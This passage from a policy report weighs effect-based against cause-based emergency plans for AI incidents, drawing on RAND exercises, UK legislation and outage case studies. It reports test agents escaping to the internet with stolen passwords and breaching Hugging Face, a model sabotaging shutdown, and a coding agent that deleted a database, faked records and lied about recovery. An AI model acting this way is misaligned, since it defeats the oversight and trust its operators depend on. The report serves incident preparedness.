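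Even the agents' motive took time to establish. Hugging Face inferred in July that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded in late August that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk's team had unusually good access, with more than a thousand complete transcripts, and OpenAI removed nothing that the team considered important to its conclusions. Investigators of an agent on an unknown server would have no transcripts.

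Responders could ask whether the agent adapts to what they do, which is easier to answer than why it is out of control. Gruetzemacher justifies escalation on the grounds that an adversary adapts, and people can often observe adaptation without knowing the motive. If an intruder returns by a new route an hour after losing the old one, closing routes one at a time will not work, whatever its motive. Defenders then need to find as many of its routes as they can and close them together. However, if an agent goes quiet, responders can't tell from that alone whether it has stopped or is waiting.

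### Stopping is easier than restarting

The cause mattered most when OpenAI decided to restart its tests. On 5 July, its responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw and brought a rebuilt server online. The tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

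This was a circuit breaker with a quick reset, operated by hand. It would have been a good response to a software fault, but it failed here because the responders repaired the hole without understanding that the agents would keep looking for others. An OpenAI team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports, but the leaders handling the July outage did not realise what it meant.

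After the second failure, OpenAI kept its measures in place. ExploitGym stayed off, less dangerous cybersecurity tests did not restart automatically, and staff had to clear each kind of work separately. This response is much closer to Gruetzemacher's rule for adversaries, although OpenAI did not need to decide whether its agents were adversaries to adopt it.

A simple calculation shows when caution of this kind is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the agents will break out again if the tests restart now, *D* the damage if they do, and *C* the cost of staying shut until investigators understand the cause. If waiting would prevent the second breakout, it is better to stay shut when

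p × D > C, or p > C / D

Suppose that keeping a test switched off for another week does 1 unit of harm and another break-in would do 50. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of a repeat is above 2%. If another week without a national network does 100 units of harm and a second emergency would do 200, the chance has to be above 50%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold widely. When stopping does little harm, responders can treat every unexplained agent as an adversary until they have evidence otherwise. But they need to know the cause much sooner if stopping cuts off hospitals and shops, and a wrong guess in either direction would do great harm.

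Most incidents that AI companies can expect are minor. Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident is an agent that attacks outside systems from a data centre until somebody notices and ends the run, which is close to what happened in July. A company can respond to an incident at that level without using his distinction on the first day.

OpenAI's new procedures appear to take this approach. When its monitors flag dangerous behaviour, staff on call should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Restarting is a separate decision, and the company plans to specify who may approve it. The same rules apply to both causes, with the stop resembling a circuit breaker and the restart resembling escalation.

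OpenAI is also adding a section on misaligned models to its existing plan for AI safety incidents, because the behaviour did not fit neatly under either safety or security. In this report's terms, the new section is a cause-specific branch. It should specify, among other things, which specialists to call, since that depends on the cause. A security engineer can find a forged password, but judging whether the same agents would try again requires someone who studies models.

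### Grading incidents without asking why

Apollo's playbook approaches the problem from the other side. Stix and colleagues took 12 scenarios from the literature and graded them by severity, meaning how many people an incident affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It falls below the economic damage at which the US government counts an event as national.
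- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and ends in human extinction.

Both scales describe effects, so an accident would get the same grade as a hostile AI that did equal damage and was equally hard to stop. Stix and colleagues discuss causes, which they divide into misalignment and "pure malfunctions". But they argue that malfunctions would occur even if researchers solved alignment, so society has to be ready for both.

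They also think that researchers understand too little about models' abilities and tendencies to build a plan on them. They work instead on three things outside the model that people can control:

- the deployment context, which is what the system is for and where it runs
- its affordances, which are the tools and resources it can reach
- its permissions, which are what it may do with them

An agent that helps run a power station, for example, should have no access to email unless it needs it, and then perhaps only read access.

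This is mostly advice for the period before an incident, while Gruetzemacher writes about what happens afterwards, so the two disagree less than their categories suggest. A company could limit every agent's permissions and still want different rules for accidents and adversaries. But the same three headings are also useful in an emergency, because responders can use a list of what an agent can reach to decide what to take away. OpenAI's first measures on 19 and 20 July were largely of this kind. Its responders ended the agents' runs, removed their accounts and cut their connections, all of which they could do without a theory of the agents' motives.

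Such a list would have been incomplete in July, because it records only what people gave the agents. These agents had acquired much more, including passwords that strangers had left exposed on the internet. Responders would need to add whatever else they found in the logs, and assume that the logs were incomplete too.

Apollo's grades are less useful on the first day of an incident. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and nobody knows the damage until the incident is over. Persistence is even easier to misjudge. By 16 July Hugging Face had cleared the intruder out of its systems, and anyone grading the incident from Hugging Face's announcement would have thought it easy to contain, even though the agents were still at work inside OpenAI.

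## Does the response to disrupted infrastructure depend on who or what caused it?

When the power or the phones fail, engineers can usually get them working again without knowing who is to blame. A government's dealings with other countries depend almost completely on the cause. The decision to reconnect a repaired system depends partly on the cause, because an intruder could still be inside.

The best evidence on foreign policy comes from Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise at RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025.

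### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours. The participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the game's first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

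RAND's table of participants adds up to 50 people, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run was the only one in which every participant was an official.

What the participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Part played by China |
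| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help. But two of the three responses involve working with China, so most of the conflict depends on whether China caused the disruption. A government that could rule China out could begin much of the diplomacy before it knew anything else about the cause. Ruling China out may be hard, though, because an agent that a Chinese company had built and then lost control of would fit two rows of the table.

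Delay also affected what participants wanted. In every run, they worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions. A government that puts off deciding whom to blame may still move towards the harshest option.

Some foreign policy measures were useful whoever was responsible. Participants wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, which is a danger after any large attack. They also wanted to set up a back channel to China in advance for dealing with a rogue AI. The same channel would be valuable if China were the suspect, because the two governments would need to avoid starting a war by mistake.

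### The no-regret list

The participants also looked for steps they would take whoever had attacked, and named three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These steps are "no-regret" only in the sense that the choice does not depend on who or what caused the disruption, and they could still do a lot of damage. Participants in every run doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of such machines. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. Without those estimates, nobody can be sure that isolating a data centre is worth the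 damage.

Much of what the participants wanted would have to exist before the attack. They asked for communications that a rogue AI could not compromise, and for backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted a detailed plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down, which they thought they would need regardless of who was behind the attack. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

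An exercise like this is a good way to learn what information people ask for and which tools they find missing. It cannot show that the tools would work, because participants did not have to restore any real infrastructure. The exercise's design also partly accounts for the importance of attribution, because the designers withheld the culprit's identity and made the uncertainty one of the things participants had to decide about. The results do not include how many people held each view. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which participants can attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those with the first four would be a better test of how much attribution matters.

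### Restoring services without a culprit

The exercise suggests that restoring services may not depend much on the cause, but real outages are a better guide. None of the five outages below involved an AI agent.

| Event | How the service came back | When the cause or culprit became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power cuts in Ukraine, December 2015 | Crews closed circuit breakers by hand within about six hours | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; US prosecutors charged Russian officers in 2020 |
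| WannaCry attack on English hospitals, May 2017 | Staff patched and rebuilt computers, mostly within a week or so | Britain and the United States formally blamed North Korea in December 2017 |
| Attack on Viasat's satellite internet, February 2022 | The company sent out tens of thousands of new modems | Western governments blamed Russia in May 2022 |
| Faulty CrowdStrike software update, July 2024 | Staff removed the bad file, often one computer at a time | The company explained it within hours |
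| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Operators restarted the grid by the next morning | Spain's government published its findings seven weeks later |

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is the clearest case of a response that depended little on the cause. To restart a grid that has lost all power, operators begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, such as hydroelectric plants, and with lines from neighbouring countries. They restore power to separate sections of the network, reconnect customers as supply allows, and then join the sections together. Spanish operators did this overnight while their prime minister was still refusing to rule out any explanation. They would have followed much the same order after a storm.

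WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. A security researcher halted most of its spread on the first day by registering an internet address that the worm checked before it ran. The researcher did not need to know who had written it. The culprit's identity mattered for foreign policy when governments formally assigned blame seven months later. Officials probably knew who was responsible before then, since intelligence agencies often know more than governments announce.

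Ukraine is a harder case, because the attackers also tried to stop the repairs. They opened the breakers by remote control and cut off about 225,000 customers. They interfered with the control centres' backup power, flooded a call centre with calls, and damaged the devices that linked the control centres to the substations. After a storm, an operator might have closed many of those breakers from a desk, but here crews had to drive to the substations. Two months later, American investigators reported that the power companies were still operating under constraints. In December 2016 attackers caused another blackout, this time in part of Kyiv.

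So the task was the same as after a storm, but the method was different. An effect-based plan can handle this if it includes a manual method for whenever operators don't trust their remote controls. That works only where there are still manual controls and crews who can use them.

A large attack by AI agents could strain even this arrangement. Agents might hit hundreds of companies at once, and each region has only a few crews who can work by hand. Restoration therefore depends on the cause if the cause also hinders the repair crews. In the second turn of RAND's exercise, participants thought critical infrastructure might be too badly compromised to recover easily, so they wanted separate backups.

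### When is a restored system safe?

The CrowdStrike failure and the May 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service had similar effects on hospital wards, where computers stopped working and staff fell back on paper. But once technicians had removed CrowdStrike's faulty file from a computer, they could trust that computer again. In Ireland, criminals had been inside the network, so every machine was suspect. The criminals handed over the key to the locked data within a week, yet the health service needed until September to restore all its servers. The size of the network and the slow process of unlocking files explain part of that delay.

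Responders who suspect an intruder usually work through something like these steps:

1. They look for the earliest trace of the intruder, and assume that the real entry may have been earlier.
2. They rebuild machines from software they know to be clean, and bring back the data separately after checking it.
3. They replace passwords and digital keys together, because an intruder who keeps a single valid one can return.
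4. They run the rebuilt system on an isolated network and watch for connections that nobody can explain.
5. They reconnect in stages, starting with the services people need most, and keep the manual method ready.

A good backup may not be enough because of the first two steps. PwC's review of the Irish attack found that the first computer became infected on 18 March, eight weeks before the ransomware ran on 14 May. With weekly backups, the newest one from before the break-in would have been eight or nine weeks old. Restoring it whole would have removed the intruder's tools, but also every patient record added since that backup. Taking the software from a clean copy and the data from a recent backup avoids most of that loss, but someone then has to check the data.

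None of this can prove that the intruder has gone. A hospital may reasonably run a suspect system on a network with no outside connections, because patients would suffer without it, while the payroll office can wait. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations to plan for running critical services while they recover, because they will not prevent every severe attack.

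At this stage, responders mainly need to know whether the cause was an accident or an intruder. The intruder's identity matters less, though a capable intruder justifies a longer search. If responders can't tell whether there was an intruder, they face the same trade-off as when restarting a suspect agent. A payroll office can tolerate the delay that comes with assuming there was one, but for a national grid that delay could mean another day without power, so grid operators have more reason to pay for fast diagnosis.

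The search takes longer if the intruder was an AI agent. The agent may have collected passwords from many places and left instructions or copies of itself on machines outside the network, so rebuilding the machines it is known to have entered may not be enough.

### Surviving first and deciding later

*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes dividing the response by time. In its scenario, set in 2030, the power is out across much of the country, people cannot get money from banks, aircraft are grounded, and hospitals are using up their backup supplies. The government suspects an attack but cannot identify the attacker.

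Most of the proposed measures would help "regardless of the actor", including exchanging threat information with companies and allies, and giving one agency clear authority over the response. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, is meant to coordinate, but it lacks clear power to direct other departments. CSIS also wants a physical operations centre where officials from CISA, the energy department, the FBI and the armed forces can work together, since the attack may have damaged the networks they would otherwise use. If the country can get through the first days, it "can buy itself time to decide" how to deal with the larger threat.

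The time mentioned in that quotation is useful only if the larger decision can wait. In RAND's exercise, it could wait if terrorists were responsible, but not if a rogue AI was spreading through the world's networks. In that case, asking China to lock down its own networks was part of containment, and every day of delay would let the AI spread further. Planners can therefore separate restoring services at home from diplomacy abroad most easily once the damage is over, and can't keep them separate while the source is still active in another country.

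### The case for spending on resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep working during a disruption and recover afterwards. It appeals to planners who can't predict causes, because a hospital generator, for example, is useful whether a storm, a spy or a software error cut the power.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life, alongside deliberate misuse and perhaps harm that AI systems cause intentionally. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now putting unpredictable AI agents into systems that were already like this.

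If so, countries should care about what remains of AI's benefits after they have paid for the damage. Jackson argues that a country which adopts advanced AI later but manages the risks better could overtake one that got there first. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year. The first country starts at once and loses 40 a year to accidents and attacks. The second starts two years later and loses only 20. After *t* years, their total gains are:

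first country: 60 × t

second country: 80 × (t − 2)

The totals are equal after eight years, and from then on the second country is ahead. If resilience costs the second country 10 a year, it catches up only after 14 years, and at 20 a year it never does.

So the argument depends on how much resilience costs and how much damage it prevents. It also depends on the early leader not using its two years to gain a permanent advantage, such as a military one. Jackson's hypothetical scenarios assume large benefits from AI to examine how different levels of damage would reduce them. They give governments a good reason to count the damage, but a government couldn't use them to decide how many generators to buy.

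Resilience also depends somewhat on the cause. Two backup systems that run the same software may protect against a broken cable but fail together when an attacker finds a flaw in that software. Ransomware gangs look for backups and destroy them. A backup intended for every cause therefore has to withstand the worst one, which usually means keeping a copy disconnected from the network and testing it. This costs more, but it also helps after an accident.

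### Britain's argument over emergency powers

Restoring services may require orders that only a government can give. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which argued that British ministers lacked the powers to intervene in an AI emergency. TIME reported that it contained 34 proposals for the government's planned AI bill. The proposals would let ministers compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. They would also require companies to report serious incidents and officials to hold regular exercises.

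The think tank modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological security, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The framework has four objectives: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Anticipation and prevention need knowledge of particular threats, but the response powers are intended for any acute incident, whether someone has misused a model or infrastructure has failed.

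Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that preparedness means accepting that companies will deploy more dangerous models more widely than one would like. Planning for effects is a political compromise here, because a government that doesn't expect to control how American companies build their models can still prepare for the consequences. Shaffer Shane also warned that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might reach for levers and find them "not really attached to anything".

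One of those laws is presumably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which already defines emergencies largely by effect. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to energy, communications or health services. A blackout could qualify whatever caused it. But this definition does not help much if ministers have no practical way to make a foreign company switch off a model within hours.

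Much of the debate has since moved to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites an official estimate that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing by more than £30 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. The bill organises its reporting rules by effect. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that companies would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Some incidents would qualify even if they had not yet disrupted any service, so the authorities could learn of an intruder in a power company's network before the power supply was affected.

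The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed going further. His clause on "last-resort powers", published in *Alex Sobel's amendment* by the AI risk campaign group ControlAI, would allow ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency". That wording seems to cover both an attack and a malfunction. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, which is also an effect.

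In September 2026 the UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a good objection if the attack comes from abroad, since a British order would not stop agents on foreign servers from attacking a British power company, but it is much weaker if the agents are running in a British data centre. Whether the switch would work depends mainly on where the computers are, which ministers could find out before they knew the cause.

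Ministers were open to some new powers. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In October the government proposed a new clause of its own. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article for UnHerd, criticised the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection powers would help most before an emergency. The House of Lords is due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

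The need to prove that AI was involved could also delay the use of a shutdown power limited to AI emergencies. In the first turn of RAND's exercise, officials faced deaths and failing water and power systems, but proof that AI agents were responsible came only a week later. Ministers who had to wait for such proof might miss the days when isolating a data centre would do the most good. Parliament could let them act on reasonable suspicion, with a short time limit and a review by a court. Or it could let them act whenever essential services were threatened with collapse, whatever the cause.

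## What is lost when plans leave causes out?

A plan organised by effect starts when somebody notices the effect, which is too late for prevention and for most warnings. Prevention and warning both depend on knowing what could go wrong and why. This is a good reason not to rely on a response plan alone, but a much weaker reason not to group the response by effect, because a government can organise its prevention differently.

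The United States already plans prevention separately, by cause. FEMA's *National Preparedness Goal* divides the work into prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, and uses "prevention" to mean only stopping terrorism. A summary of the goal by Sagadahoc County, Maine, describes the other four areas as "all-hazards by design". Planners can still neglect prevention in practice, as Britain's did in their influenza strategy.

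### Early warning

The warning signs of an emergency depend on its cause. Before a theft, an employee might ask for access their job does not require. A fragile power grid has too little spare capacity, or backups that fail their tests. A scheming model, meaning one that pursues its own aims while appearing to share its developers', might behave better whenever it recognises a test. Spotting these signs takes different specialists, and a grid engineer would not notice a scheming model.

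Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list the signs for loss of control. They work for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and they borrowed their method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who watched for troop movements and missile preparations. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation, such as picking out vulnerable users and exploiting them
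- deception, which includes leaving out important facts
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or hiding errors
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access or computing power that nobody granted
- goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but causes harm in new situations
- drift, where a model gradually becomes less safe during use

They found examples of all seven in experiments or ordinary use. In one set of trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide this, and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible.

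In the database case, staff with a plan for data loss would restore the data from a backup, which is the right first step. But if they treated the incident as ordinary data loss, they would have no reason to look for fake records or to doubt what the agent told them about recovery.

The think tank also proposes a scale for how far the danger has progressed:

| Level | What people have observed |
| --- | --- |
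| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies of the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

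Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. A plan triggered only by serious harm would therefore start very late.

The scale needs more work before officials can rely on it. Its creators don't say which level we are at today or what to do at each level. The July break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place. It began in a test, as at Level 1, but the agents also used stolen passwords, tampered with records and broke into another company, which sounds more like Level 4. Some of the evidence is also loose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, though human programmers write insecure code too.

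Warnings are useful only if people have agreed what to do about them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than after release. There were also no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition with criteria for detection, better benchmarks, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly. They warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger.

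Plans that leave causes out may make warning signs harder to recognise, because people need some idea of what a sign might be warning of. The signs that OpenAI missed before the July break-in support this concern.

However, a full emergency response to every early sign would be unworkable. Suppose a monitor had flagged all six cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its 141,006 test runs, and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other runs. It would have raised 141 false alarms, and only about 4% of its 147 alarms would have been real. A team could investigate that many alarms, but it couldn't shut down a data centre for each one. Early signs are therefore better suited to triggering less disruptive measures, such as closer monitoring or tighter permissions.

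The warning signs of different causes also become more alike as the event approaches. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect unauthorised resource acquisition to show up as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission and attempts to copy data out. A security team would look for the same things if it suspected an intruder or a disloyal employee. A plan for leaked weights could therefore take effect as soon as the team detected an attempt to copy them, before anyone knew who or what was responsible. Detecting the danger earlier takes specialists in each cause, but their warnings can still activate a common plan.

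### Prevention

Preventive measures mostly work against particular causes. Staff vetting and automatic checks of storage settings are examples, as is alignment training, which guards against a model copying itself by trying to give it the goals its developers intended. Limits on what an agent can access reduce the damage from both malfunctions and misaligned goals, but do little about a thief who already has the weights.

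Planners who know only the total chance of a leak can't tell which of these measures to buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vetting would stop half of insider leaks and storage checks would stop three-quarters of accidental ones. The table gives the yearly chance of a leak from each cause in two companies, treating the chances as small enough to add:

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
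| Accident | 4% | 1% |
| Insider | 3% | 6% |
| Foreign state | 2% | 2% |
| Model copying itself | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 10% | 10% |
| Reduction from vetting | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| Reduction from storage checks | 3 points | 0.75 points |

Both companies face the same total risk, but if the two measures cost the same, Company A should buy the storage checks and Company B should vet its staff.

American policy has recently moved towards prioritising some risks over others. In the executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), the White House told officials to review critical infrastructure policies and "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". According to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), a consultancy's summary, the resulting strategy directs resources to the risks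 considered most significant instead of preparing for every possible threat.

This is a reasonable way to set a budget, but it doesn't settle how to organise a response. A town can spend most of its money on flood walls and still use the same shelters after a flood or a fire.

A government also cannot rely on prevention alone. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI concentrate on development and spread, but they expect these two steps to become harder to control as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered similar performance for a tenth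 of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

Safeguards are not enough either, because some developers release models without them. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model without virology knowledge is less helpful to scientists fighting disease.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to act at the later steps as well, in three ways. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files:

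- Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff contact details private.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to recognise such emails.
- Remedy limits the damage after it succeeds, for instance because the company has placed misleading documents among the real ones.

This is a strong argument for preparing for effects, but it does not justify ignoring causes. Bernardi and colleagues write that planning these measures "begins with a threat model". They suggest choosing one harm, such as a break-in to sensitive computers, then listing the uses of AI that might lead to it and the damage that might follow. The result is much like a bow-tie diagram with the break-in as the knot.

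In their examples, measures that act later tend to work for more causes. Their avoidance measures for attacks on infrastructure include international agreements on cyberterrorism, which would not prevent a software fault. Their remedies include backup power for hospitals, which would also help after a storm.

It is uncertain how well such measures would work against advanced AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. Even measuring resilience requires some attention to causes. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), for example, chooses what to measure partly by working out the causal chains that might lead to a shock.

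### Stopping the source

If somebody uses an AI model to help start an epidemic, health services can follow their pandemic plan, because patients need treatment and officials need to slow the spread whatever started the outbreak. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers the US government already treats as priorities, including biological attacks. This is a good reason not to write a separate medical plan for epidemics that involve AI.

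Nothing in an ordinary pandemic plan would lead anyone to an AI model that helped someone prepare the outbreak. If investigators know that AI helped, the developer can restrict the model, search its records for other users with similar requests, and warn companies whose models have the same ability. If nobody knows, health services might contain the outbreak while someone else uses the model to prepare another.

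This objection applies to grouping the response itself by effect, because restricting the model is part of the response. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when it could not stop the agents at their source.

The escalation criteria from Gomez and colleagues only partly solve this problem. The first test is whether AI was a causal factor, so an outbreak of unknown origin might not qualify. Cases where AI helped with a biological weapon go straight to the highest level, but only if someone notices the help. The developer might miss it, and doctors treating the first patients would have no reason to ask about it.

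Planners could reduce this loss by adding one step to the pandemic plan. If investigators suspected an outbreak was deliberate, they would ask AI developers to search for related activity, without waiting for evidence that AI was involved. The search would intrude on users' privacy, so it would need legal limits, but it would not delay medical care.

If the attacker ran an open-weight or stolen model on private computers, no developer would have records of its use. Learning that a model had helped would still be useful, because the authorities would then know that other people might be able to do the same.

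### Harms with no single triggering event

Some catastrophes might never trigger a response plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any sudden event and without AI systems conspiring to take power.

They argue that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have a reason to serve human interests even when nobody forces them to. That reason weakens if AI does more of the work. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might pay less attention to its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

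The economy could look healthy throughout, with rapid growth and new technology. Nobody would report a leak, a runaway agent or a blackout. The seven indicators of loss of control might not help much either, because they mostly describe models that misbehave, and in this scenario every model could be doing what its user asked.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow build-up that ends in a sudden event. In a scenario set in 2040, years of manipulation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment have weakened society. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow.

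An effect-based plan would start with the blackout. Engineers might know how to restart the grid, but the plan would probably also rely on working banks, public trust and cooperation between governments. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, much of that is lost before the power fails.

A response plan organised by cause would do little better. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the harm to many people and institutions following their own incentives, and Kasirzadeh attributes it to several problems that make one another worse. Neither identifies a single cause that planners could write a chapter about. The objection is therefore to relying on emergency plans for this kind of harm, whether they are organised by effect or by cause.

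Regular monitoring is a better fit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how well people can still understand legislation. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Governments could set thresholds at which they must review a trend or limit the use of AI in important decisions. But Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set them, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may not recognise some of the harms in advance. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

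In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that the process would be so smooth. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political opposition and social conflict. Expectations about AI could cause a sudden upheaval before the technology does.

This correction is useful but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but fear that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it. If Jedlička is right, there may be an obvious event after all, such as a general strike or widespread riots. Officials would then probably turn to their plan for civil unrest, which might restore order without changing anything that led people to protest.

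## Can one plan start from the effect and still use the cause?

Yes, planners can do this in at least two ways. They can write a common core with branches, so that responders start with the steps that suit every cause and turn to a cause-specific branch once they know enough to choose one. Or they can use capability-based planning, in which a government lists what it must be able to do in a crisis, such as order the isolation of a data centre, and checks each item against many emergencies. A core with branches is mainly for the people on duty, while capability-based planning is for the officials who decide, perhaps years earlier, which staff, equipment and legal powers those people will have.

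### When is it worth waiting for the cause?

After the common steps, responders have to choose a branch or wait until they know more. Waiting is worthwhile if knowing the cause would improve their choice enough to outweigh the harm from the delay.

Suppose an AI agent has damaged a company's systems. Responders have stopped it, and can now either reset quickly or keep everything shut for a long time, much the same choice that OpenAI faced in July. Investigators put the chance of an accident at 70% and the chance of an adversary, meaning an agent that will look for another way in, at 30%. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units of harm:

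| Response | Loss after an accident (70%) | Loss with an adversary (30%) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick reset | 10 | 100 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 |
| Prolonged hold | 40 | 50 | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43 |
| Whichever is better, if they know the cause | 10 | 50 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 |

If they have to decide at once, they should reset, because the expected loss is 37 if they reset and 43 if they hold. If they knew the cause, they would reset after an accident and hold against an adversary, for an expected loss of 22. Knowing the cause therefore reduces the expected loss by 37 − 22 = 15.

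If each hour of delay adds 5 to the harm, responders should wait at most three hours to learn the cause. But some containment measures, such as disconnecting the damaged systems and replacing passwords, suit both causes. If these reduce the added harm to 1 an hour, responders can wait up to 15 hours. These shared measures make the cause more useful because they give investigators time to find it.

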